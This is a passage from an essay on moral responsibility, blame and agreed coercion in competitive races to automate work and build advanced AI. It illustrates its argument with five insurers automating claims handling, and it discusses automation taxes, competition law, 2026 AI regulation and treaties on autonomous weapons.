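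English law sets similar limits on duress, the defence for people who commit crimes under threat. In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that even a threat of death does not excuse murder. In *R v Hasan* (2005), it denied the defence to people who choose to associate with criminals when they should have foreseen threats of violence. By analogy, a company that enters the race to build advanced AI, knowing that its rivals will press it to cut safeguards, has a weaker excuse than the fifth insurer, which was in business long before anyone automated.

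Even people with an excuse can owe something to those they harmed. Erin Kelly argues in *Reparative Justice* (2018) that people can be at fault enough to owe repair for an unjust harm without being fully culpable. In *What Is an Excuse* (2018), Kelly describes responses to wrongdoing that don't aim to make the wrongdoer suffer, such as asking for an explanation or an apology. So even if the pressure largely excuses the fifth insurer's directors, the hauliers can still demand their money and an account of what went wrong.

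### How each party adds to the pressure

The insurers also created for one another the pressure they use as an excuse. In the earlier numerical example, each firm that automated reduced what the others could earn with underwriters by 1.5. The first firm automated although it was under no pressure. The fourth could have survived without automating, but by automating it reduced what the fifth could earn with underwriters from 5.5 to 4, too little to survive.

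The fifth insurer to automate has the best excuse, but its decision also does damage. Until it automates, any of the other four could go back to human underwriting and survive on 5.5, provided it could still hire underwriters. After that, none of them can survive going back alone.

Only pressure that existed when a firm decided can excuse its decision. After ten years, all five chairmen may say that everybody was automating, but this was false when the first one decided and only partly true for the second. Firms that all decide at once are harder to judge, because each acts on what it expects the others to do. Some may have helped create that expectation. If a chief executive tells investors that the whole industry will be automated within two years, and then automates because everyone expects it, part of the pressure on the firm comes from its own chief executive's forecast.

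### "If I don't, someone else will"

Firms and researchers also defend themselves by saying the outcome would have been the same without them. Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has not noticeably harmed anyone. But the villagers go just as hungry as before.

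A haulier who moves to a cheaper, automated insurer is a little like one of these bandits, though he isn't stealing anything. His premium is a tiny part of the fifth firm's income. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that such acts often have a small chance of a large effect. Suppose the firm's board will automate once it has lost a thousand customers. If a haulier who leaves has a one in a thousand chance of being the thousandth, his expected effect is a thousandth of the whole, the same as if the thousand hauliers had divided it equally.

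Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that many collective harms have no such trigger. The board may never set a number and may just grow more worried as sales fall. In later work, she argued that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result is still undecided and could fail because too few people act that way. On this view, a haulier who stays with the fifth firm helps it keep its underwriters even if his premium alone changes nothing. But this gives him only a modest reason to stay. Jonathan Wolff, in his chapter of Browne and McKeown's book, notes that some contributions are so small that it would seem strange even to consider blaming anyone for them.

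A supplier or developer that a competitor would replace is in a different position, because it may do a great deal of harm itself. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli give two examples in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. If Jim injures Sally, he is responsible for her injuries even if John would have hurt her otherwise. And if Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join, each is liable, even though the house would have burned down without her fire. Similarly, if all five insurers use the same faulty system and the fifth wrongly rejects a haulier's claim, it still owes him the money, even though the other four would have rejected the claim too.

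Whether someone else would have done it matters more when a company is deciding what to do next. Suppose a leading AI developer considers leaving the field and expects its rivals to build the same systems four months later than it would have. Its rivals would replace it almost completely, but the delay could still matter a great deal. Suppose also that a safeguard that would prevent a permanent loss of human control is equally likely to be ready at any time in the next ten years, and that the dangerous systems will arrive within that period. The four-month delay then has a 4 in 120 chance, or about 3%, of allowing the safeguard to arrive first, which is a large effect for one company to have.

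The developer would also have to consider what else its exit would change. New medicines might arrive four months later. If the next company in line were less careful, and this raised the risk of losing control by five percentage points, leaving would do more harm than good. Developers often say they are more careful than their rivals, and this may be true, but a developer that says so can't also claim its presence makes no difference. If it stays because it is more careful, it should be able to name the safeguards it uses and its rivals don't. It should also reconsider staying if it drops those safeguards under pressure.

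### Young's alternative to blame

Iris Marion Young thought that looking for someone to blame was often the wrong response to injustices like Sandy's, in which many people acted within accepted rules. Under what she calls the liability model, which comes from the law, an agent is responsible for a harm if it caused the harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge of the situation. Finding some people guilty usually clears everyone else. The model also takes the normal state of affairs for granted and treats the harm as a departure from it that calls for punishment or compensation.

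Young kept the liability model but added another, the social connection model. Under it, everyone who contributes to the processes that produce a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing them. People have this responsibility because they take part, whether or not they are at fault. It is mainly about the future, and they can meet it only by acting with others. It also requires them to question what the liability model treats as normal, such as the rule that a machine may settle insurance claims.

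Young had a practical reason for this. People who feel accused tend to look for somebody else to blame, and when an injustice is structural they can always find someone. Firms do this when they blame their rivals for their own automation. Young also noticed that when one sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. She saw this as a reason to change the conditions under which all the factories compete, though a factory owner might use it as an excuse.

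In her unfinished last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, Young suggests four guides to what each participant should do: their power over the processes, privilege (how much they gain from the injustice), interest in ending it, and collective ability (how well they can act with others). Young did not write about AI, but her guides can apply to the main groups involved in automation.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
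|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Can build in human approval and an easy way back | Earn more when firms automate more | Want sales, but also need to keep control of their systems | High, since only a few companies lead |
| Adopting firms | Decide which staff and skills to keep | Save on wages, if competition lets them keep the savings | Many boards would rather keep people in charge | Can work through trade associations |
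| Investors | Can replace directors or withhold money | Receive the profits, and many could live with less | Depends on what else they own | Large funds can vote together |
| Governments | Can bind every firm in their territory | Save on officials' pay | Need public support, though perhaps less once they have automated | Can negotiate with one another |
| Users | Very little alone | Get cheaper or faster services | Suffer when the systems make mistakes | Can form associations and unions |

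Governments and leading developers should do the most, because they have the most power and could bear the cost. A developer could refuse to sell a claims system that buyers have no practical way to overrule. The insurers have less power, but each could keep a few trained underwriters, and their trade association could help them pay for this jointly.

A pension fund that owns shares in all five insurers is in an unusually good position to act, because it gains nothing when one of them takes customers from another. It could ask all five boards to keep people in charge of disputed claims, which each board would prefer anyway. A clerk with a small pension in that fund has hardly any influence over it, so we should expect her to do much less.

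Users matter mainly for what they know. A haulier whose claim the system rejects can't tell whether he has found a rare mistake or a common one, but his trade association could collect rejected claims from all its members and publish the error rate. A claims handlers' union would probably hear about the system's failures before the directors did. Young likewise argued that victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it, because they know most about the harm and outsiders who act without them may make it worse.

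None of these groups has to do everything at once. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, compares the discretion Young allows to that of a parent who must make sure a child learns to swim but has a good deal of choice about how and when.

### Objections to responsibility without blame

This discretion could let people put off their responsibility indefinitely. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that people who delay too long can be to blame for it. Otherwise, however many years they did nothing, they would only be told that they ought to act from now on. Barry and Ferracioli ask what Young would say about the same consumers and executives after twenty years of inaction. If she excused those years, they would have had little incentive to act. If she held them responsible for those years, her view would be much closer to the liability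 model.

Barry and Ferracioli add that it would be unfair to expect less of people who have wasted their own capacity to help. Their example is a country that can't improve working conditions because it spent too much on its armed forces. The same unfairness could arise among the insurers if one has dismissed all its underwriters and another has kept twenty. The second now has more power to restore human judgment, so by Young's first guide it should do more, although the first did more to create the problem.

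Gunnemyr thinks that Young could accept Nussbaum's point without giving up her main idea. A new chief executive is not to blame for debts the company already had, but is to blame if she ignores them. This seems right, and it also applies to the board that inherits an automated insurer. Its members did not cause the handover, but they will deserve blame if they could start training underwriters again but don't try.

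Gunnemyr's own, more basic objection is that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. He uses Maeve McKeown's example of teenage girls whose parents sell them to brothels in Thailand, where they must work until the owner decides that they have paid off their price. People who could obstruct this trade without giving up much should do so, even if they have never taken part in it. Similarly, activists who campaign against fur farming usually don't wear fur. A retired insurance regulator who uses no AI, but could show a parliament how to inspect claims systems, would have this kind of responsibility.

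McKeown has suggested in reply that everyone takes part in the global economy, and so in every unjust process within it. On this view the regulator takes part too, but participation becomes much less useful for deciding who should act, since almost everyone participates.

Being part of a harmful process is not enough to make someone open to criticism for failing to change it, because some participants cannot reasonably do anything. A girl locked in a brothel is part of the process that harms her, but it would be absurd to criticise her for not reforming it. Gunnemyr distinguishes people like her, who have an excuse, from people who could act but have a more important duty. A claims handler who would lose her job for reporting the system's errors might belong to the second group if she has two children to support. She has a reason to speak up, but her children may give her a stronger reason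 to keep quiet. If she later finds another job, the reason to speak up may become the stronger one.

Gunnemyr proposes that people have responsibility for structural injustice because they helped cause it, are morally at fault for it, benefit from it, can reduce it, or have ties to the victims. These reasons often apply to different people. The first insurer helped cause the handover, the supplier benefits from it, and the government is best able to limit it. This account seems more useful than Young's for automation because each reason suggests a different demand. We can ask the first insurer to explain itself, the supplier to pay for retraining, and the government to legislate.

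In *Power and Responsibility*, Schiff worries that Young, by tying responsibility to power, leaves out people who have none. This is unfair to Young, who explicitly says that victims can share responsibility. Schiff is more persuasive in proposing that we ask how to increase people's capacity to respond. For claims handlers, that might mean a legal right to see how often the system is wrong.

Barry and Ferracioli also defend the liability model. One party's liability does not cancel another's, so a factory owner and the companies that demand ever lower prices from him can both be liable. They think Young overlooks how much of Sandy's trouble comes from bad decisions by politicians. They also doubt that blame puts people off, because campaigners who blamed Nike for sweatshops got many shoppers to care about them. Their version of liability already allows for pressure, since it exempts people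 who could act only by making great sacrifices.

Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young but admits what he calls a punishment dilemma, in which blame does not fit structures but it is intolerable if nobody answers for the harm. The dilemma is less severe for automation than for many other injustices because much of the conduct can be traced. Minutes and contracts show which boards automated, when they did so, what they expected to lose by refusing, and whether they knew about the system's errors. The liability model can deal with directors who could have refused with tolerable losses or who hid mistakes. Young's model is more useful for the hauliers, small investors and late adopters, who did little or nothing wrong but whose help would be needed to remedy the harm.

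### Whether anyone could have stopped it

How much blame is appropriate also depends on whether anyone had the power to change the situation. McKeown thinks Young paid too little attention to this, and divides structural injustice into three types. It is pure if nobody intended or could foresee it and no agent can remedy it. It is avoidable if it is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but don't. It is deliberate if powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going because they benefit. According to Herrmann (2026), in *Liability, commitment and moral responsibility*, McKeown's examples are climate change for the pure type, homelessness for the avoidable type and sweatshops for the deliberate type. McKeown doubts there are many pure cases, and holds powerful agents morally responsible for the other two types.

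*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies these types to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare their systems. High scores bring a developer customers, citations and prestige, so researchers work on whatever the popular tests measure. Branford and Kraft argue that this harms researchers who lack the money for large experiments, and speakers of languages that the tests neglect. They class the benchmark race as an avoidable structural injustice, because the harms are now well known and the most influential laboratories could change how the field measures progress. It still resembles a pure structural injustice in some ways, since no single actor created it and most of the people who keep it going mean well.

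They also mention conduct that is harder to call well-meaning. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, but neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI had announced a model that did well on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said its team had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit".

Branford and Kraft show that a few laboratories have great influence over benchmarks, but not how much a laboratory would lose by using it to benefit others. The loss is probably small. A developer would hardly lose its customers by publishing its results in twenty more languages, but it might if it stopped building more capable systems. So we can't simply apply their conclusion to the race to automate. The benchmarks are still a useful test of what developers say about pressure. If a company won't change how it reports its results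 when doing so would barely hurt its business, it is less believable when it says that only competition prevents it from making changes that would hurt more.

Within one country, the race to automate is an avoidable injustice wherever it systematically threatens workers and citizens with domination or deprivation. Kulveit and colleagues have described how people could gradually lose their influence, so governments can no longer claim that this was unforeseeable. None of the five insurers can end the race on its own, but their government could require all of them to keep people in charge of disputed claims. If it doesn't, the injustice will have been avoidable, even though four or five boards can truthfully say that they could not have prevented it alone.

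Part of the race may be deliberate. If the company that sells the claims system lobbies against such a law because it profits from the insurers' dependence, it helps maintain the pressure it cites in its sales pitch. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, objects that McKeown's types depend heavily on intention, which she doesn't analyse. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguishes what we intend from what we do intentionally. A developer that releases a new model to attract customers may foresee that its rivals will then cut their testing. In Bratman's terms, the developer brings about those cuts intentionally without intending them. It is unclear whether McKeown should call the result avoidable or deliberate.

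Bufacchi also fears that the deliberate type brings us back to ordinary personal wrongdoing, which the idea of structural injustice was supposed to go beyond. This worry matters little in the case of the lobbying company. We can blame the company for wrongly keeping the insurers under a pressure that they exert on one another.

The race between countries is harder to classify. Suppose only the American and Chinese governments, acting together, could slow it. The outcome is foreseeable, so by McKeown's definition it isn't pure. But neither government can remedy it alone, and they aren't a single agent unless they have some way of deciding together, so it isn't clearly avoidable either. McKeown's types leave a gap between outcomes no one can change and outcomes one powerful agent could change.

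Even without its rival's cooperation, each government can propose a limit, say what inspections it would accept, and offer to slow down if the other does. These steps would set it back far less than slowing down alone, so the fear of falling behind is a poor excuse for not taking them. A government can say it was unable to stop the race only after it has made a serious offer and been refused, because until then it doesn't know whether it could have.

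## Agreed coercion as a remedy

A government that proposes a limit on AI to its rival asks both to give up something that neither dares to give up alone. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general case for such bargains in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). On a shared pasture, each herdsman gets the full value of an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add cows until they ruin the pasture. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules with penalties that most of the people affected accept.

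Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience, because herdsmen who respond to them lose out to those who don't. He thought people accept compulsory taxes, even if they dislike them, because voluntary taxes would put those who pay at a similar disadvantage. The coercion can be mild, as when a city uses meters and fines to make all-day parking expensive instead of banning it. Hardin's own aim was to limit how many children people have, which is far more intrusive, but his reasoning about pastures doesn't depend on it. The Staffordshire potters who asked for a law against child labour in 1863 wanted agreed coercion of this kind.

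### Hockey players without helmets

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick badly injured the Boston player Teddy Green. Another player told Newsweek that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. The economist Thomas Schelling begins a paper on such choices with this story (Schelling, 1973, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*). He adds that Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed to wear a helmet from then on but didn't, as television viewers in Boston could see.

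Some players feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would make them play slightly worse. If only one player wears a helmet, only he has this disadvantage, but if they all do, nobody gains an advantage over the others and everyone's head is safer. A rule requiring helmets can therefore give each player something he wants but can't get by his own choice.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claims that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling's paper reports no such vote, only what one player expected. Later events suggest that many players didn't need a rule. According to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 for players who joined after 1 June, and let those already under professional contract opt out by signing a waiver. Only about 30% of players went without helmets in the season before the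 rule. If the disadvantage had been as serious as players feared, far fewer would have chosen to wear them. Hockey may have been closer to an assurance problem, in which wearing a helmet became easier as more players did it.

Schelling also notes that making an act compulsory can change how people judge whoever does it. A baseball player might look cowardly if he chose to wear a helmet, but nobody thinks he is timid for wearing one when the rules require it. Similarly, shareholders may think an insurance chairman is sentimental if he keeps his underwriters while his rivals automate. They would have no reason to think so if the law required him to keep them.

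### Promises and penalties

Schelling describes two kinds of better outcome that people miss when they act separately. Some, as in assurance problems, last without enforcement once everyone expects them. Others need coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's, because people would otherwise be tempted to defect.

Suppose all five insurers in the earlier assurance example have automated, and each earns 6. If three of them bring back their underwriters together, each has two automated rivals and earns 7. The other two then do better by doing the same. An agreement that takes effect once three firms have signed would make all three better off, and none would want to leave it, so it would need no fines. Two firms could start alone if they could bear earning 5.5 for a while, because a third would then earn 7 by joining them. This assumes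 they can still find underwriters to hire.

Each of the five insurers would also need to see that the others had kept their word. Schelling argues that if people would rather go unarmed as long as others do, reliable checks could help even where nobody can ban weapons. The insurers could let a shared auditor count their underwriters and read a sample of claims files.

To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed the gain. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm gains 0.039 per task-position by automating 63% of its tasks instead of the agreed 35%, so a fine of 0.04 would be enough if every cheat were caught. If inspectors caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed 0.157.

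Neither promises nor penalties would help the ten companies in the niche for human advisers. All ten could keep their advisers only if someone, such as a government, paid the difference.

A treaty between two states needs less enforcement if their governments believe the danger is high. In the earlier model of a race to superintelligence, a state that puts the risk of losing control at 10% gains 10 by racing while its rival holds back, so a penalty slightly above 10 would deter it. If it puts the risk at 30%, it would lose by racing first, and good inspections may be enough. Evidence of the danger can therefore partly replace penalties, provided both governments believe it.

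### A tax on automation

In the model behind *The AI Layoff Trap*, each automated task costs the industry 0.35 in sales, but the firm that automates it loses only 0.07. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose to charge the firm for the rest. With five firms, the tax per automated task is

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28

With the tax, the firm's most profitable rate of automation becomes

a = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k = 0.70 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35

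The tax lowers automation from 63% to 35%, the rate the firms would have chosen together. It doesn't have to be set exactly right. A tax half as large would lower automation only to 49%, but firms would still get three quarters of the possible increase in profit if the government returned the revenue to them.

Whether the firms would vote for the tax depends on what the government does with the revenue. At a rate of 35%, each firm pays 0.098 per task-position. Compared with nobody automating, each firm is 0.022 better off without the tax, 0.037 worse off if the government keeps the money, and 0.061 better off if the government returns all of it in sums that don't depend on how much a firm automates. The firms would do as well with the tax as without it if they got 60% back, or only 20% if the rest went to workers who spent half of it on the industry's products. A government that returned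 less might still have good reasons for the tax, but the tax wouldn't be mutual coercion among the firms, because they would be better off without it.

Retraining could make the tax smaller. If laid-off workers recovered 50% of their lost wages instead of 30%, ℓ would fall to 0.25 and the tax to 0.20. A universal basic income would support workers, but in the model firms would go on automating 63% of their tasks, because the payments don't change what they save by automating the next one. A tax on profits would fail for a similar reason, since a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

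The tax fits the five insurers badly. Their claims handlers don't buy lorry insurance, so the formula gives a tax of zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the tax has to be higher than the formula's result when AI raises a firm's output and lets it take sales from rivals. A tax on the number of automated tasks also doesn't affect which tasks a firm automates, so an insurer could pay it and still let the system make its most important decisions. A law requiring a person to decide disputed claims would be better suited to preventing a handover.

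### Why firms may not keep a private agreement

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why firms in their model wouldn't restrain themselves by agreement. Each firm would gain by breaking the agreement. The damage is spread over so many firms that no pair of them has much reason to bargain. Firms can't see how much their rivals have automated, whereas a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records. And because automation is hard to reverse, punishing a firm later for cheating doesn't undo the automation.

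An agreement among only some of the firms is also unstable. Suppose its members choose the automation rate that is best for them jointly, while the firms outside the agreement automate 63%. The gains below are per task-position, compared with no automation.

| Firms in the agreement | Tasks each member automates | Gain of each member | Gain of each firm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.022 |
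| 2 | 56% | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.061 | – |

The members always do better than they would with no agreement, but a firm outside it does even better. If one of the five leaves, its gain rises from 0.061 to 0.081, even though the other four respond by automating more. If only three firms have agreed, a fourth would lose by joining.

A tax in one country has a similar weakness, because firms may move the automated work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries act together or adjust for the tax at the border, as some climate policies do for carbon. This is fairly easy for insurance, because the government can apply its rules to every policy that a haulier in the country buys, wherever the insurer keeps its computers. It is harder for a software company that sells mostly to foreigners, because it would pay a tax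 that its competitors abroad would not.

### Groups that make their own rules

Private agreements sometimes last longer than such models predict. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources, and compared irrigation systems and coastal fisheries in detail. Of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-managed systems. Of 44 groups of fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation.

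Ostrom looked for specific rules that led to success but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She instead found broader conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. It was clear who could use the shared resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and people who contributed more got more of the benefits. Most of those affected could help to change the rules. Monitors answered to the users or were users themselves. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government accepted the users' right to make rules, and large systems had several layers of organisation. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported these conditions.

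In laboratory experiments, talking helped people limit their use of a shared resource. Groups of eight repeatedly decided how many tokens to invest in it. They would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in total, but game theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64. Without communication, they invested even more. When they could talk face to face, they often agreed to invest less and mostly kept their promises, although nobody could enforce them. Groups that chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum. But when the experimenters introduced the fines, people used them so often that the cost outweighed the gain.

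This is a reason to doubt that promises between competitors are always empty. But people in a laboratory risk small sums of their own, whereas a chairman who keeps an expensive promise may lose his job to someone who won't. The five insurers meet several of Ostrom's conditions, because they are few, know one another and work in one country. The leading AI developers are also few, but it is less clear who belongs to the group, because newcomers can build on models that others have released for download. Neither group has a government that recognises its right to make rules, since competition law often forbids competitors to agree on how they will compete.

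### Competition law

American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good purpose may not make them legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a court couldn't ask whether competition was bad for the public in a particular trade. The five insurers would face the same problem if they defended an agreement to keep their underwriters by arguing that competition on premiums leads to bad decisions on claims.

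AI developers now face such a case. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money. The complaint also cites as evidence a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

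These are allegations, and public replies to an essay are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the lawsuit shows the difficulty. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage, but they do object to companies agreeing to slow down together, which would protect each of them from that disadvantage. A rule against joint restraint would do particular harm in an assurance problem, where companies may need only to talk and exchange promises.

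Huamani reports that Amodei expected this problem and wanted the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. Companies may also ask for a law together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken competition law by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt lorry companies. So American insurers could petition the legislature, as Wedgwood and the other potters did, for a rule they may not be allowed to agree on in private. Sports leagues have more freedom to set their own rules, partly because teams need common rules to play one another.

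### Laws, talks and proposals in late 2026

American states have passed the main laws aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, a first among the states according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

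These laws put the same duties on all large developers under their jurisdiction, though smaller developers escape many of those duties and a state can do little about a foreign developer that does no business there. The laws hardly restrain automation, since a developer could publish an honest framework, report every incident and still hand all its research to AI. They don't apply to an insurer that only buys a claims system. For a developer covered by the New York law, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue, so it would not outweigh a strong temptation to break the law. The laws could still help with an assurance problem, because reports and audits let each developer learn something about what the others are doing.

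The federal government has relied on an executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which officials can get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In practice the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an October analysis on the website Lawfare, this is effectively a licensing system. Rivals can't tell whether it binds them equally, because officials have intervened case by case and, as The Information reported in November, refused to release details of the framework. The system can delay a release, but it doesn't limit what a developer does with a model internally or which decisions customers later hand over to the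 model.

International talks on autonomous weapons deal more directly with the decisions that states may automate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters midway through a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding, so the talks do not yet restrain anyone.

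The 98 states could write a treaty of their own, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without several of the largest military powers. Schelling's paper suggests when this would be worthwhile. He points out that if enough whaling ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing by restraining themselves, however many of them agree to do so. But two neighbours that mainly fear each other can both gain from a treaty that Russia and the United States ignore, although a country that fears Russia would gain much less from it.

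Proposals to limit advanced AI go furthest, though none is binding yet. Aguirre wants governments to set hard legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and chipmakers to build those caps into their hardware. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems strictly liable for harm the systems cause, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Aguirre would start with national rules and add international agreements later, and he thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make specialised AI chips.

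A cap on computing power would hold all developers to the same limit, which is easier to check than a promise to be careful. It would not affect them equally, since a developer far below the cap would lose nothing at first. It would restrain the development of superintelligence but not most automation. Aguirre wants powerful AI tools to remain available, and the insurers' claims system might need far less computing power than the cap allowed. His plan would therefore rely on other laws to address most of the slow loss of control in ordinary firms.

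### Dissenters, bystanders and rival states

Hardin asks only that a majority agree, so a minority may have to obey rules it voted against. Suppose four insurers support a law that keeps people in charge of disputed claims, and a fifth wants to automate everything. The law coerces the fifth in the ordinary sense, by threatening to penalise it for something it wants to do. If the other four face an assurance problem, they would keep people in charge anyway once they knew the others would, so the threat is hardly their reason for doing so. If they face a temptation, each would like to break the rule, and the threat stops it. The four are then coerced too, but they have little to complain about, because they asked for the threat knowing it would apply to them.

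The hockey league avoided much of this problem by letting established players opt out. That worked because playing without a helmet gave them at most a small advantage, and they eventually retired. An exempt insurer would take customers from the rest and would have no reason to leave the market. Requiring everyone's consent avoids coercing dissenters but gives each of them a veto, as in Geneva. A veto also lets a party that would benefit from the rule hold out for a payment.

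People who agree on a rule may also be imposing a burden on others. Schelling warns in a footnote that racketeers enforcing silence and conspirators organising a monopoly have solved the same kind of problem as his hockey players. Hockey players bear most of the injuries themselves, so their agreement does much to justify the rule, but if five insurers agree to keep all their underwriters, thousands of hauliers pay higher premiums. The subscribers who sued the AI companies make this objection, and their lead lawyer adds that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are not an acceptable way to control a danger to everyone.

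This is a good reason to let a legislature or regulator decide the terms after hearing from the hauliers and claims handlers, who might prefer a narrower rule than the insurers would write. Having a person review only disputed claims costs far less than having one review every claim, and the hauliers would benefit from the review. But a national legislature doesn't represent foreigners, and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could leave the rest of the world with risks it didn't agree to.

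Agreed coercion is harder between states because they have no government above them to enforce the agreement, as Hardin's herdsmen do. Ostrom's farmers and fishers often managed without an outside enforcer, but most of them had the same neighbours for years and lived under a state that kept the peace. Two great powers can at least watch each other and answer a small breach with a small penalty, such as suspending some trade. If they have an assurance problem, knowing that a rival would respond to a breach by racing again may be enough to keep both to the agreement. If they are tempted to cheat, each needs a penalty it can impose on the other without starting a war, and the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* might be hard to keep within that limit.

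Restricting trade is a safer penalty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Countries that supply advanced chips could similarly sell them only to states that accept inspections and a cap on computing power. This would work only while the suppliers stayed united and outsiders couldn't make equally good chips. It would also work better against large training projects, which need many chips in places inspectors can find, than against the automation of armies, which may need only a software update.
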